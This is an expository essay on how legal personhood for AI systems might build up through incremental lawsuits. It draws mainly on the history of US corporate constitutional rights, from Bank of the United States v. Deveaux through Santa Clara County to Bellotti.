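# How legal personhood for AI systems could accrete through incremental litigation

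## What legal personhood is and how courts extend it

Legal personhood is the status of having one's own rights or duties under the law. Every human being has it from birth. Corporations, universities, towns and states also have it, and ships have an unusual form of it. American law does not currently treat artificial intelligence (AI) systems as legal persons, and several states have passed statutes to keep it that way. But personhood can also develop without a formal grant. American corporations gained their constitutional protections over two centuries, through separate lawsuits about taxes, contracts and election spending, and no single decision made them persons. Courts could gradually make similar rulings for the companies that make AI, companies that AI agents run, and perhaps AI systems themselves.

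### A bundle of separate rights and duties

A legal person is usually defined as anything that can hold a legal right or bear a legal duty. This definition is easy to apply but reveals very little about what any particular person may do. Kurki argues in *Legal Personhood* (2023) that it also fits hard cases poorly. A simple label of person or non-person would misdescribe the historical status of both slaves and married women, for example. In the American South before the Civil War, slaves were property for most purposes, yet prosecutors could charge them with crimes and they could appeal their convictions. Married women lost much of their separate legal status under the old common law and gradually recovered it.

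Kurki's alternative, the bundle theory, divides legal personhood into parts: protection of life and liberty, the capacity to own property, immunity from being owned, access to the courts, the power to make contracts, and responsibility for crimes and injuries. An adult of sound mind has all of these, but an infant has only some of them. In many legal systems an infant can own property and sue through a representative, but cannot make a binding contract and is not legally responsible for what it does.

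Kurki admits that the theory draws no sharp line between persons and everything else. This is a minor problem when following a string of lawsuits, because the broad definition can settle what counts as a legal person and the bundle then shows how much the label matters in a given case. Courts do sometimes decide a case on the definition, though. In 2014 a New York appeals court refused to treat a chimpanzee as a person because it could not bear duties. Kurki points out that infants would fail the same test.

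Three holders show how far bundles can differ.

| | Adult human | Business corporation | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns property | Yes | Yes | No |
| Makes contracts | Yes | Yes, through its agents | Yes, for purposes such as repairs and supplies |
| Sues in its own name | Yes | Yes | No, the owner sues |
| Others can sue it by name | Yes | Yes | Yes, in admiralty (maritime) cases |
| Others can own it | No | Yes, through its shares | Yes, outright |
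| Constitutional rights | Full set | Some, through court rulings | None of its own |

The ship is the most unusual of these legal persons and the most instructive for AI, because it is a made object with an owner. The classic description comes from *Tucker v. Alexandroff* (1902). Russia had sent a naval conscript to Philadelphia to join the crew of a cruiser under construction there, and he deserted. A treaty allowed the arrest of deserters from Russian ships, so the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether the cruiser, launched but unfinished, was a ship yet. The justices held that it was. They wrote that a hull is "a mere congeries of wood and iron" before launching but "acquires a personality of her own" once afloat. A ship can make contracts, commit a tort (a civil wrong for which the victim may claim damages), and be liable for its own debts. A court can sell it to pay them, and the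 sale clears the earlier claims against it.

Nearly everything in that bundle is a burden on the ship, and it exists to benefit people with claims against the ship, whose owner may be overseas. Anderson (2023) traces the bundle to the maritime lien, a claim that attaches to the vessel itself, and argues that shipping used this device to get the same economic results as the early corporation. Anderson calls the vessel "property come to life in the eyes of the law".

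Courts treated ships as legal persons when this helped private creditors collect, but rejected attempts to extend the idea further. Missouri once allowed people to sue a steamboat by name, and in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Steamboat Burns* case (1869), an owner who had defended his boat in its own name tried to appeal in that name too. The Court dismissed the appeal, holding that a state could not give "an inanimate object, without sense, or reason, or legal capacity" the right to bring proceedings in the federal courts. The owner was free to try again under his own name. Half a century later, in *The Western Maid* (1922), the Court called a ship's personality a fiction and refused to use it to make the government liable for torts involving its vessels.

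### Natural persons, juristic persons and two sources of rights

Lawyers sort legal persons into two kinds. A natural person is a human being or, in some proposals, another being that receives rights for its own sake. A juristic person is an entity, such as a corporation, that has rights and duties because this is useful. *Beyond Personhood* (Baeyaert, 2025) treats the history of juristic persons from Roman law onward as a matter of practical governance, not moral worth. On that reading, an AI system would qualify only if treating it as a person were useful, whether or not it was conscious. Baeyaert sees a difficulty with this, because the law can hold a corporation's shareholders, directors and officers to account, but an AI system does not inherently have such people.

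Different kinds of legal person hold different rights. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2026), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, set out three options for advanced AI: leave it an object, attach a juristic person to it, or recognise it as something like a natural person. A juristic person would hold derogable rights, which the law may limit or withdraw, potentially including free speech and contract. The third option would bring non-derogable rights, which for humans include life, due process and freedom from slavery. They think object status is adequate for the systems of 2025 and tentatively prefer the third option for some future ones. They warn that hybrids of the three are likely to fail.

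That warning applies directly to litigation, which tends to produce hybrids because each case settles one right and leaves the others undecided. The law of ships is some evidence that a hybrid can last. But the hybrids that worry Alexander and colleagues involve systems that people might think have interests of their own, which nobody has seriously thought about ships.

A second distinction is between legal capacity and constitutional rights. Legal capacity is the ability to own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in one's own name. (Kurki notes that writers use the phrase in several senses; this is the practical one.) Corporations generally get it from statutes, when their founders create a new legal person by filing papers under a state's company law. They get constitutional rights when judges decide that words such as "person" or "speech" in the Constitution cover them. An entity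 can have one without the other, and the American practice of extending constitutional rights to corporations is unusual. Kurki observes that business corporations are legal persons all over Europe, yet European human rights doctrine typically does not treat them as holders of such rights.

The difference also affects how hard it is to undo a mistake. A legislature that regrets giving an entity legal capacity can amend the statute, but only a later ruling or a constitutional amendment can undo a ruling that the federal Constitution protects that entity.

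### How a right accretes

Courts take up questions about rights because one side in a dispute raises them to help its case, not because the court has set out to decide who deserves to be a person. A company facing a tax, a fine or a claim for damages has good reason to argue that the Constitution protects it. Its lawyers care about winning that case, whether or not the argument later helps someone else.

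The judge may accept the argument and give reasons, but quite often only assumes that the right exists, because the company would lose anyway or because the other side has not contested the point. Strictly, such an assumption is not a precedent. But a later brief cites the case, a later judge sees no reason to reopen an undisputed point, and after a few such cases the citations look like settled law. The equal-protection rights of corporations grew in roughly this way out of *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886), a tax case. One right can also help an entity win another. An entity that owns property will want a court to protect it, and once the entity can appear in court, it seems odd to refuse it notice and a hearing.

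Legal personhood does not necessarily keep expanding once courts begin to extend it. By the early nineteenth century, American judges were treating ships as liable in their own name, but the ships gained almost no rights as a result. This is probably because nobody stood to profit from such rights, since a ship's owner could ask a court directly for whatever the owner wanted. Corporations, by contrast, had managers and shareholders with money at stake, who kept suing in the company's name.

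How much a ruling adds depends on the stage of the case. A defendant usually starts by asking the judge to dismiss the suit. Because nothing has been proved yet, the judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal claim. If the judge refuses to dismiss, the case continues, and the defendant can raise the same defence again when there is more evidence. In 2025, for example, a federal judge let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* proceed despite a chatbot company's free-speech defence, but left open whether chatbot output is speech.

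A preliminary injunction is an order that preserves the existing situation until trial, often by stopping officials from enforcing a new law. The challenger must show that it will probably win, that it would meanwhile suffer harm that money could not repair, and that fairness and the public interest favour the order. The judge's prediction may prove wrong at trial, but the order can still have a large practical effect, because the law may go unenforced for years and the state may rewrite it rather than keep fighting in court. The losing side can appeal immediately, which is seldom possible when a judge refuses to dismiss a case.

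A final judgment decides who has won and stops the parties from litigating the same claim again. If it comes from a federal trial court, no other judge has to follow it, even on the same court. A published decision of a federal court of appeals binds the federal trial courts in its region, and the Supreme Court's reading of the Constitution binds every court in the country. Even then, only the holding is binding, meaning the legal conclusion the court needed to reach its result. Later courts may find its other remarks persuasive but don't have to follow them.

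A settlement ends a case by agreement and creates no precedent, though others can usually still cite earlier rulings in the case. A company that expects many lawsuits can therefore use settlements to influence which cases set precedents. It can pay to end the case with the most sympathetic victim, if the victim agrees, and pursue an appeal in the one where a poorly drafted statute makes the company's argument look good.

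### What a constitutional right is good for

Most constitutional rights restrain only the government, a limit lawyers call the state action requirement. A developer can invoke the Constitution if a state agency orders it to delete an AI model. But if the developer chooses to delete the model, the speech and due-process guarantees do not apply, even if courts have declared the model a person. However, a court that awards damages in a private lawsuit can count as the government for free-speech purposes, which is why a company can raise free speech as a defense when a grieving family sues it. The Thirteenth Amendment, which bans slavery, is also an exception because it applies to private owners as well as the state.

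Even against the government, the holder of a right can lose. Judges ask how strong a justification the state has for its law, and they use three main levels of scrutiny:

- **Rational basis** is the default for ordinary economic regulation. The law stands if it has a reasonable connection to any legitimate aim, and the government nearly always wins.
- **Intermediate scrutiny** demands an important aim and a reasonably close fit between the law and that aim. Judges apply it to laws that treat the sexes differently and to many rules about the time, place or manner of speech.
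- **Strict scrutiny** demands a compelling aim and a law that restricts no more than it must. Most laws that face it fail.

The parties therefore spend much of a constitutional case arguing over which level of scrutiny applies. A statute might require every developer to keep a working means of suspending its models, which means stopping them while preserving their weights, the numbers fixed by training that determine what a model does. Judges who saw this as a product safety rule would apply rational basis review and almost certainly uphold it, but judges who saw it as a content-based restriction on speech would apply strict scrutiny and require the state to prove that nothing less restrictive would work.

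### Whose right is it?

If a state ordered a chatbot suspended, the developer (the company that trained the model and controls its weights) might object that the order censors its speech or takes its property. The operator (the company or person that runs the model or offers it to the public, often the developer itself) might raise the same objections. Users might claim a right to keep receiving the chatbot's output. Someone might also sue in the name of the AI system, or of a company whose business decisions an AI agent makes. A Delaware proposal addresses such companies.

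Developers and users are already legal persons, so their claims require no new doctrine about what an AI system is. A company run by an AI agent would also be a juristic person, although the agent would not be. Only a suit in the AI system's own name would require the court to recognise a new kind of person.

Ehrett (2026), who opposes AI personhood, doubts in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* that the distinction will hold. Ehrett argues that law develops by analogy, and that perhaps the "cleanest and most straightforward path to de facto AI personhood" is a developer's claim that its chatbot's output is the company's own protected speech. Ehrett treats claims made for AI systems themselves, modeled on the chimpanzee suits, as a separate and more ambitious argument.

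This protection is only de facto because the right belongs to the developer, which can decline to assert it and switch the model off at any time. A successful speech claim could stop a regulator about as well as a right held by the model would, but only while the developer wants the model running. Judges may also eventually cite the developers' victories in a case where the claimant is an AI-run company or an AI system. The question is whether rights won by developers, operators and users can come to protect AI systems, or can have the same effect without any court calling an AI system a person.

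## How corporations won standing, contract and due-process rights

In 1809, American corporations won their first constitutional right in the U.S. Supreme Court, the right to sue in federal court. A bank's lawyer had persuaded the justices to look past the bank to the people who owned it.

### The people behind the bank

Congress chartered the Bank of the United States in 1791 as a privately owned national bank. Georgia's legislators wanted it out of their state, so they taxed its Savannah branch. The Bank refused to pay, and its officers admitted that they hoped to bring the dispute before the Supreme Court. In April 1807 a man acting for the tax collector, Peter Deveaux, entered the branch and took two boxes of silver worth about $2,000.

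The Bank's directors expected little from Georgia's state judges, so they sued Deveaux in federal court. Article III of the Constitution opens those courts to disputes "between Citizens of different States", a phrase not written with companies in mind. The directors' lawyer, Horace Binney, argued that the Bank was a group of people who were citizens of states other than Georgia and were the real parties to the case. He did not claim that the Bank itself was a citizen. Justice William Johnson, who first heard the case in Georgia, rejected Binney's argument. He reasoned that the members' citizenship was irrelevant because the silver belonged to the Bank and they could not have sued for it in their own names.

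The U.S. Supreme Court reversed in *Bank of the United States v. Deveaux*. Chief Justice John Marshall held that the Bank's charter, which allowed it "to sue and be sued", gave it the legal capacity to appear in court but did not give any particular court jurisdiction over its suits. He wrote that a corporation, an "invisible, intangible, and artificial being", is "certainly not a citizen". But the people suing in its name may be citizens, and he reasoned that the dispute was in substance between them and Deveaux.

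Marshall had little authority for this. He admitted that some English cases, in which judges had taxed corporations as "inhabitants" of a town, gave better support for calling the corporation itself a citizen. He relied most on a case in which the City of London had sued a man in a court run by its own mayor. The judges on appeal looked behind the corporate name, saw that members of the corporation had been judging the corporation's claim, and threw out the judgment. Marshall also noted that his own Court had repeatedly decided cases involving corporations. Nobody had questioned its power to do so, so he conceded that these decisions were not authority, but he gave them "much weight" as evidence of what lawyers took for granted.

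Binney argued that a company may assert a right because it represents people who have that right. This is the original American form of members'-rights reasoning. Because the company's members are human beings with every constitutional right, the reasoning sets no obvious limit on the rights a company could claim. Under the rival approach, judges treat the company itself as the holder and consider whether the right suits that kind of entity. They can then allow it property and contracts, which it needs to function, and refuse it the rest.

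Winkler (2018), in *We the Corporations*, argues that critics misread the history when they blame corporate rights on the idea that corporations are people. The lawyers who tried to limit corporate rights, beginning with Deveaux's counsel, were usually the ones insisting on corporate personhood, while the companies' lawyers asked judges to look past the corporation to its members. The Court still based corporate rights on members' rights in *Citizens United* (2010), the case on corporate election spending.

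Marshall's rule had a visible weakness from the start because he never explained who the members of a corporation were. If he meant the shareholders, the Bank should probably have lost, because the Supreme Court had already held that every plaintiff must come from a different state than every defendant, and at least one of the Bank's many shareholders very likely lived in Georgia. The rule could also hurt people with claims against companies. In a companion case, *Hope Insurance v. Boardman*, John Quincy Adams, the future president, represented two Boston men suing a Rhode Island insurer. The justices reversed the judgment for lack of jurisdiction, apparently because nothing in the record established the citizenship of the insurer's members, although Winkler reports that Adams won.

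Congress had a simpler fix. When it chartered a second national bank in 1816, it expressly gave the bank access to the federal courts, and the Supreme Court upheld the grant in *Osborn v. Bank of the United States* (1824). But most companies had state charters and had to rely on *Deveaux*.

### Charters as contracts, and the power that states kept

Business corporations gained the most from *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), a case about a college. Dartmouth operated under a royal charter of 1769. In 1816 New Hampshire's legislature enlarged the board of trustees, created a board of overseers above it and turned the college into a university under state influence. The old trustees sued William Woodward, an officer who had sided with the new board, to recover the college's records and seal. They relied on the Contract Clause of the Constitution, which bars states from passing laws "impairing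 the Obligation of Contracts".

Marshall held that the charter was a contract. The donors had given money and the trustees had taken on their duties in reliance on the Crown's promise, and New Hampshire had inherited the Crown's obligations. The state therefore could not change the terms without the trustees' consent. Marshall again described the corporation as an artificial being, this time adding that it has only the properties that its charter gives it or that its existence requires. Later opponents of corporate rights quoted that line. But Marshall was protecting a bargain among human beings, so *Frankenstein's Baby* (Atkinson, 2022) counts the case as a precedent for looking through the corporation to its members.

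Bank, bridge and turnpike companies had charters, some of which contained valuable promises, such as an exemption from taxes. After *Dartmouth*, a company could enforce those promises against the state. The Court limited this right in *Charles River Bridge* (1837), where it refused to read an unwritten monopoly into a toll bridge's charter, so a company could enforce only what the legislature had plainly promised.

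Legislatures found a more complete answer in the *Dartmouth* decision itself. Justice Joseph Story wrote in his concurrence that a legislature that wants the power to change a charter must reserve it when it grants the charter. States began doing so routinely. Massachusetts passed a general law in 1831 that made future charters subject to amendment or repeal, and New York put a similar power into its constitution in 1846. These reserved-power clauses make the state's right to amend a charter part of the original agreement, so an amendment does not break that agreement.

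Courts enforced the clauses. In *Greenwood v. Freight Company*, decided in the early 1880s, Massachusetts had repealed the charter of a Boston freight railway and let a new company take over its route. The justices upheld the repeal but made clear that the old company's existing property and its contract claims survived for the benefit of its shareholders and creditors.

The reserved power is a full answer only to the constitutional argument based on the charter. A company that could find protection elsewhere in the Constitution would not need the charter. A legislature that created a special kind of company for AI agents to run would face the same problem, even if it reserved the power to abolish the form.

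### Contracts across state lines

Twenty years after *Dartmouth*, a debtor's legal defense put much of the country's interstate commerce at risk. The Bank of Augusta, a Georgia corporation, had bought bills of exchange (written orders to pay, widely used in the cotton trade) in Mobile, Alabama. Joseph Earle refused to pay them, arguing that a corporation created by Georgia had no power to make a contract in Alabama. The trial judge agreed.

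Daniel Webster, who had argued for Dartmouth, represented the banks in *Bank of Augusta v. Earle* (1839) and tried to extend *Deveaux*. Article IV of the Constitution entitles citizens of each state to the "privileges and immunities" of citizens when they are in another state. Webster reasoned that if courts could look through a corporation to its members to decide federal jurisdiction, they could also do so to apply this clause, and the members' privileges would include doing business in Alabama.

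Chief Justice Roger Taney refused to extend *Deveaux* beyond the question of who may use the federal courts. If shareholders wanted to make contracts as individual citizens, he answered, each would also have to be liable for the company's debts in full. They could not claim rights as a group of citizens and then avoid those debts by calling the company a separate entity. That objection applies to members'-rights reasoning generally, and it is hard to answer.

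The bank won anyway, on much narrower grounds. Taney wrote that a corporation has to stay in the state that created it but can send agents elsewhere, and that courts should presume other states permit this as a courtesy unless they have said otherwise. Alabama had not said otherwise. Companies could now rely on their contracts across state lines, but only as long as each host state allowed it. The Court kept to this position in *Paul v. Virginia* (1869).

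### Almost a citizen

By the 1840s large companies had shareholders in many states, which made *Deveaux* nearly unworkable because a federal court's power to hear a case could depend on where one obscure investor lived. In *Louisville Railroad v. Letson* (1844), a New Yorker sued a South Carolina railroad for breach of contract, and the railroad pointed to its members to try to get the case out of federal court. According to the U.S. Supreme Court reporter's summary, the railroad objected that a federal court could not hear the suit unless every member was a citizen of South Carolina, and that one member was itself a corporation with members of its own.

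The justices stopped basing a corporation's citizenship on its shareholders and held that a corporation counts as a citizen of the state that chartered it. According to Lewis (2022), in *Bank of the United States v. Deveaux*, this overturned the limits of the earlier decision. The case does not fit Winkler's pattern very well. The company was relying on its members to stay out of federal court, and the justices widened corporations' access to the federal courts by treating the corporation as a person in its own right.

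Several justices disliked calling a corporation a citizen, and the Court soon changed its explanation while keeping the result. In *Marshall v. Baltimore and Ohio Railroad* (1853), the lobbyist Alexander Marshall claimed that the railroad owed him $50,000 for getting a favourable law through the Virginia legislature. The Court first had to find that it could hear the case. Justice Robert Grier wrote that courts would presume a corporation's members to be citizens of the state that chartered it, and that nobody could offer evidence to the contrary. The Court then ruled against Marshall because it would not enforce a secret contract to influence lawmakers.

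The presumption was plainly false for many companies, but it let judges reason about a corporation's members, as in *Deveaux*, while reaching the same outcome as *Letson*. Federal courts used this fiction for about a century, until Congress defined corporate citizenship in the statute in 1958.

### California taxes the railroads

The Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868 mainly to protect people newly freed from slavery, gave corporations a better text on which to base their claims. It bars a state from depriving "any person" of life, liberty or property without due process of law, and from denying "any person" the equal protection of the laws. Because both clauses refer to persons, a company did not have to be a citizen to claim these rights.

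The claim first succeeded in a case about Chinese workers. California's 1879 constitution banned corporations from employing them, and the state charged Tiburcio Parrott, of a quicksilver mining company, with breaking the ban. Atkinson found that lawyers for the company and for the Chinese consulate ran a joint defence. Wealthy Chinese merchants and the mining and railroad companies had long done business together and often hired the same attorneys, so neither group was using the other. California's attorney general replied that a corporation was "the child of the State" and had to obey its parent.

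In 1880 two federal judges, Ogden Hoffman and Lorenzo Sawyer, struck down the ban because it violated the rights of the Chinese workers. That was enough to decide the case, but they also found that it violated corporate rights. Hoffman wrote that there are "natural persons" behind the artificial being, and that shareholders' property deserves the same protection as anyone else's. He compared a law aimed at corporations to one aimed at a race.

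The same constitution let other owners deduct a mortgage from the taxable value of their property, but denied the deduction to railroads and other "quasi public" corporations. Most railroads had borrowed heavily against everything they owned, so the deduction would have left them with little to tax. The Central Pacific, the Southern Pacific and several smaller lines refused to pay in full, which put more than a million dollars of public revenue at stake. *The Untold Story of the Corporate Rights Movement* (Winkler, 2018) counts more than 60 suits that the Southern Pacific's own lawyers called "test cases".

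The railroads owned property in many counties, so they could choose which of these suits to fight hardest. They also had a receptive judge in Stephen Field, a friend of the Central Pacific's president, Leland Stanford. Supreme Court justices still spent part of the year hearing cases in the regions, and Field's region included California.

San Mateo County's suit produced the first important opinions, in 1882. The county asked Field and Sawyer to send the case back to state court. They declined, and went on to discuss how the Fourteenth Amendment might cover a corporation, though the motion did not require it. If it did, they suggested, that would have to be "because the artificial entity is composed of natural persons" whose rights the corporation carries. They said they were expressing no opinion on the point and invited the lawyers to think about it. Atkinson calls this a roadmap, and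 the railroads' lawyers followed it.

Field then ruled for the railroad. He wrote that it would be "a most singular result" if the Constitution stopped protecting people when they joined a corporation. In his view, the amendment shielded everyone from unequal laws, whether "the despised laborer from China, or the envied master of millions". California had argued that a company with special privileges from the state could fairly bear special burdens. Atkinson notes that Field and Sawyer never answered this argument, and that they sometimes described the right as belonging to the shareholders and sometimes as belonging to the company. Later lawyers could quote whichever version they needed. The *San Francisco Chronicle* called the whole idea "too absurd for discussion".

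### Conkling's journal

The county appealed, and in December 1882 Roscoe Conkling argued the railroad's side in the Supreme Court. The justices had reason to listen to him because he had led the Republican Party in Congress, had turned down a seat on the Court earlier that year after the Senate confirmed him, and had sat on the committee that drafted the Fourteenth Amendment. He produced the committee's unpublished journal and said it proved that the committee had changed "citizens" in an early draft to "person" in order to include corporations.

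This was untrue. Winkler found that the drafters never altered the wording as Conkling described, and concludes that he set out to deceive the Court. According to a Boston University account of Winkler's research, Conkling's fellow lawyers discovered the falsehood, and he took no part in the railroad's later cases.

Atkinson (2025), in *The Northern Man and His Corporations, the Southern Man and His Slaves*, argues that John Bingham, the amendment's main author, did think about corporations and regarded their rights as worth protecting. If he is right, Conkling's conclusion is more plausible than the evidence he gave for it. But that would not show what the state legislatures thought they were approving when they ratified the amendment.

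The Court never ruled on Conkling's argument. San Mateo's case lasted until 1885, by which time the two sides had agreed to let the result in Santa Clara County's case decide theirs. While the Court was still considering San Mateo's case, Field wrote to John Norton Pomeroy, one of the railroad's lawyers, and passed along memoranda from two other justices that he said were "intended only for your eye".

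### Santa Clara and the headnote

Field had also ruled against Santa Clara County, in 1883, and the county's appeal reached oral argument in January 1886. In their brief, the county's lawyers denied that corporations were persons for all the purposes of the Fourteenth Amendment. Before the argument began, Chief Justice Morrison Waite announced that the Court did not want to hear about whether the Equal Protection Clause applied to these corporations. "We are all of opinion that it does," he said. Delphin Delmas, arguing for the county, promptly conceded that corporations were of course persons under the amendment and said he presumed no one had ever questioned it.

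The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad Company* on May 10, in an opinion by Justice John Marshall Harlan. It ruled against the tax because the state board had wrongly included the value of fences in its assessment of the railroad's property. Harlan wrote that the Court therefore did not need to consider the constitutional questions.

The statement about personhood comes from the court reporter, J. C. Bancroft Davis, who prepared the decision for publication. Davis printed Waite's remark before the opinion and wrote in the headnote, the summary at the top of a published case, that the railroads were persons under the Equal Protection Clause. A headnote has no legal force. Waite knew what Davis was doing and thought it mattered little because the Court had, in his words, "avoided meeting the constitutional question in the decision".

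Historians disagree about how to interpret this. Winkler blames Davis for misrepresenting the case. Others cited by Atkinson think that the published remark was an afterthought, or that Waite meant only that the shareholders' property had protection. Atkinson's own explanation relies on *Yick Wo v. Hopkins*, which the Court decided on the same day. San Francisco officials had refused laundry permits to Chinese owners, and the justices struck down the practice using the broad idea of equal protection that Field and his colleagues had developed in California. Atkinson suggests that, after a decade of linked corporate and Chinese cases, the justices regarded the point about corporations as already settled.

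That seems a better explanation than a clerical accident, because Waite spoke for the whole Court and nobody objected. But it does not supply the missing reasons. *Yick Wo* protected a human being, and a court could accept it in full and still deny that a railroad was a person. Field thought the Court had left the matter unresolved, and in another of the railroad tax cases he complained that his colleagues had avoided a question "of transcendent importance".

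### From a remark to settled law

In *Missouri Pacific Railway v. Mackey* (1888), Field wrote for the Court that "it is conceded" that corporations are persons under the Fourteenth Amendment, and cited *Santa Clara* without adding a reason. He came closer to giving one the same year in *Pembina Mining Company v. Pennsylvania*, where he described corporations as associations of individuals united for a special purpose.

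In *Minneapolis and St. Louis Railway v. Beckwith* (1889), a railroad challenged an Iowa law that made railroads pay double the value of livestock killed on unfenced track if they did not settle promptly. The company claimed that the law violated its equal-protection and due-process rights. Justice Field treated *Santa Clara* as having decided that a corporation is a person and applied this to due process as well, but upheld the law.

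In all three cases the company lost, so the justices could affirm corporate personhood without striking down anything.

The effects came later, beginning in 1897, when the Court used the Equal Protection Clause to strike down a Texas law that made railroads, but not other defendants, pay their opponents' attorney's fees in certain small claims. In *Smyth v. Ames* (1898), railroad shareholders challenged the maximum freight rates that Nebraska had set. Harlan, who had avoided the question of corporate personhood in *Santa Clara*, wrote the opinion and cited that case to show that corporate personhood under the amendment "is now settled". The Court threw out the rates because they denied the railroads a fair return on their property.

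Winkler reports that between 1868 and 1912 the Supreme Court decided 28 Fourteenth Amendment cases about the rights of Black Americans and 312 about the rights of corporations. The figures come from Collins's *The Fourteenth Amendment and the States* (1912). The Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Long March of the Corporate Rights Movement* gives the total as 604, so corporations account for about 52% of the cases and Black Americans for less than 5%.

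The counts are consistent with one another, but they measure lawsuits rather than victories. The same review claims that corporations won most of their 312 cases. But Atkinson cites the historians Ruth Bloch and Naomi Lamoreaux, who call the protection corporations received "very limited" because they so often lost, as in *Mackey* and *Beckwith*. The counts are better evidence of who could afford to keep suing than of who won. Atkinson adds that even the losses helped, because they left corporations with a recognised status that later litigants could use under other parts of the Constitution.

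### Why the rulings kept accumulating

Money explains much of how corporations won these rights. Winkler points out that for a company, a lawsuit against a costly regulation is another business expense, and even a losing suit may discourage legislators from trying again. The Bank of the United States and the Southern Pacific each refused to pay a tax and let the state try to collect it, a risk few ordinary taxpayers would take. They could also afford almost any lawyer. For the *Santa Clara* appeal, the railroads had a former justice of the California Supreme Court, Silas Sanderson, and two sitting U.S. senators, George Edmunds and William Evarts.

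They also had different goals from their opponents. Creed Haymond, one of the railroad's lawyers, said they aimed to extend the Fourteenth Amendment to corporations as well as to escape the tax. A company that expects to be in court for decades will spend money to win a favourable rule. Santa Clara County needed its tax revenue, and its lawyer conceded the constitutional point in one sentence. That left no one in court with both a reason to argue that corporations were not persons and a client willing to pay for the argument.

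AI developers are in much the same position as the railroads, and because they have shareholders, they can use Binney's argument unchanged. An AI system has no members, so its lawyers would have to argue that the entity itself holds the right, an argument that corporate lawyers mostly tried to avoid.

Courts' unargued assumptions may matter more for AI than money does. In *Artificially Intelligent Persons*, Banteka (2021) reviews American decisions on the personhood of artificial entities from 1809 onward and observes that courts today rarely discuss the subject because they usually presume the answer. Banteka concludes that the conditions judges have relied on do not support personhood for AI. But the review can cover only the reasons judges wrote down, and they wrote down very few in *Santa Clara* and the cases that built on it.

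## How corporations won speech rights, and which rights they were refused

By the end of the nineteenth century, corporations could use the Fourteenth Amendment to protect their property. The amendment also protects liberty, but the Supreme Court soon said that this protection covered only human beings. American courts treat free speech as a form of liberty, so the rule was an obstacle to corporations claiming speech rights against the states.

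### Property without liberty

The rule came from a dispute over life insurance. Missouri barred life insurers from denying a claim over a false answer on the application unless the matter misstated had contributed to the death. A Minnesota company wanted to prove that its customer Eber Roloson had lied about his health, but the trial judge would not hear the evidence, and the jury awarded Roloson's estate $11,050. The company argued that Missouri had taken away its liberty to make contracts. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against it in *Northwestern National Life Insurance Company v. Riggs* (1906). Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that the Fourteenth Amendment protects "the liberty of natural, not artificial persons".

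Harlan gave no reason for this in *Riggs* and cited no precedent. Within three months he cited his own sentence from that case as precedent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Western Turf Association v. Greenberg* (1907). A California racecourse that had ejected a ticket holder was objecting to a state law that required it to honour its tickets. Harlan wrote that a corporation has no liberty under the amendment. This rule went against corporations, but it formed in much the same way as corporate personhood had after *Santa Clara*, through an assertion that was later cited as precedent.

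Corporations lost little at first by being denied the liberty protected by the Fourteenth Amendment, because most of what they wanted counted as property. In *Pierce v. Society of Sisters* (1925), a Catholic teaching order and a military academy, both corporations, challenged an Oregon law that required nearly all children to attend public schools. The justices repeated that corporations cannot claim that liberty, but ruled for the schools because the law would have destroyed their businesses.

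### Newspapers and the NAACP

Also in 1925, the Court began to treat freedom of speech and of the press as part of the liberty that the Fourteenth Amendment protects from the states. Corporations owned many newspapers, and if corporations had no liberty under the amendment, a state could in principle silence those papers.

In 1934 Louisiana's legislature, under Huey Long's influence, imposed a 2% tax on the advertising receipts of newspapers with a circulation above 20,000 a week. Thirteen papers had to pay, and twelve of them were critics of Long, according to Encyclopedia.com's *Grosjean v. American Press Co., Inc*. Nine publishers, all corporations, sued, and the state's lawyers invoked the rule from *Riggs*.

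The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the tax in *Grosjean v. American Press* (1936). Justice George Sutherland dealt with the corporate question in three sentences and did not mention *Riggs*. He wrote that a corporation is not a "citizen" but is a "person" under the due process and equal protection clauses, the ones at issue. He spent far longer on the history of English newspaper taxes, and concluded that Louisiana was trying to limit "the circulation of information to which the public is entitled". This is an early form of listeners'-rights reasoning, the argument that the Constitution protects speech for the sake of the people who receive it.

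*Grosjean* did not settle the matter for organisations outside the press. Three years later, in *Hague v. CIO*, the Court protected union organisers whom Jersey City had stopped from holding meetings and handing out leaflets. But a law-review note, *Non-Natural Persons; "Liberty"; Due Process*, records that only the individual plaintiffs could maintain the suit. The Court dismissed the claims of the others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, a corporation.

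In 1956 an Alabama judge ordered the NAACP, the country's largest civil rights organisation, to give the state its membership lists. Two years later the Supreme Court went further than it had in earlier cases and let the NAACP assert its members' right to keep their membership private, since they could hardly go to court to protect their anonymity without giving it up. This may be the most convincing use of members'-rights reasoning in the history of corporate rights, because the members needed the right and had no safe way to claim it themselves.

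In *NAACP v. Button* (1963), the Supreme Court held that the NAACP, although a corporation, could challenge a Virginia law by asserting either its own freedom of expression or its members' rights. The law had widened the state's ban on soliciting legal business to cover the NAACP, which found plaintiffs and paid lawyers for lawsuits against segregation.

### Speech protected for its audience

None of this helped an ordinary business that wanted to advertise, because the Court had held in 1942 that the First Amendment did not protect purely commercial advertising. The Court abandoned that position in *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council* (1976).

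Virginia treated advertising prescription drug prices as unprofessional conduct, and the same drug could cost several times as much at one pharmacy as at another. Consumers who wanted to know the prices, not pharmacists, challenged the rule, and the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects those who receive information as well as those who send it. This protection requires a willing speaker, so a consumer could not use the decision to force an unwilling pharmacist to advertise.

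Two years later, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti*, Justice Lewis Powell applied the same idea to politics. Massachusetts legislators had repeatedly tried to get voters to approve a graduated personal income tax. State law made it a crime for a business corporation to spend money to influence a ballot question that did not materially affect its business, and declared that questions about taxes on individuals never met that test. A company could be fined $50,000 and its officers imprisoned for a year. Two banks and three companies, including Gillette, sued because they wanted to campaign against the tax.

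The state's highest court ruled that corporations do not have the same speech rights as human beings. It reasoned that a company's speech rights come from its property rights, so the company may speak only when its property or business is at stake. This was a reasonable way to reconcile *Riggs* with the newspaper cases.

Powell replied that the state judges had asked the wrong question. He wrote that courts should ask whether the law "abridges expression that the First Amendment was meant to protect", not whether corporations "have" First Amendment rights. In his view, debate about taxes was plainly that kind of expression, and its value to voters did not depend on who was speaking.

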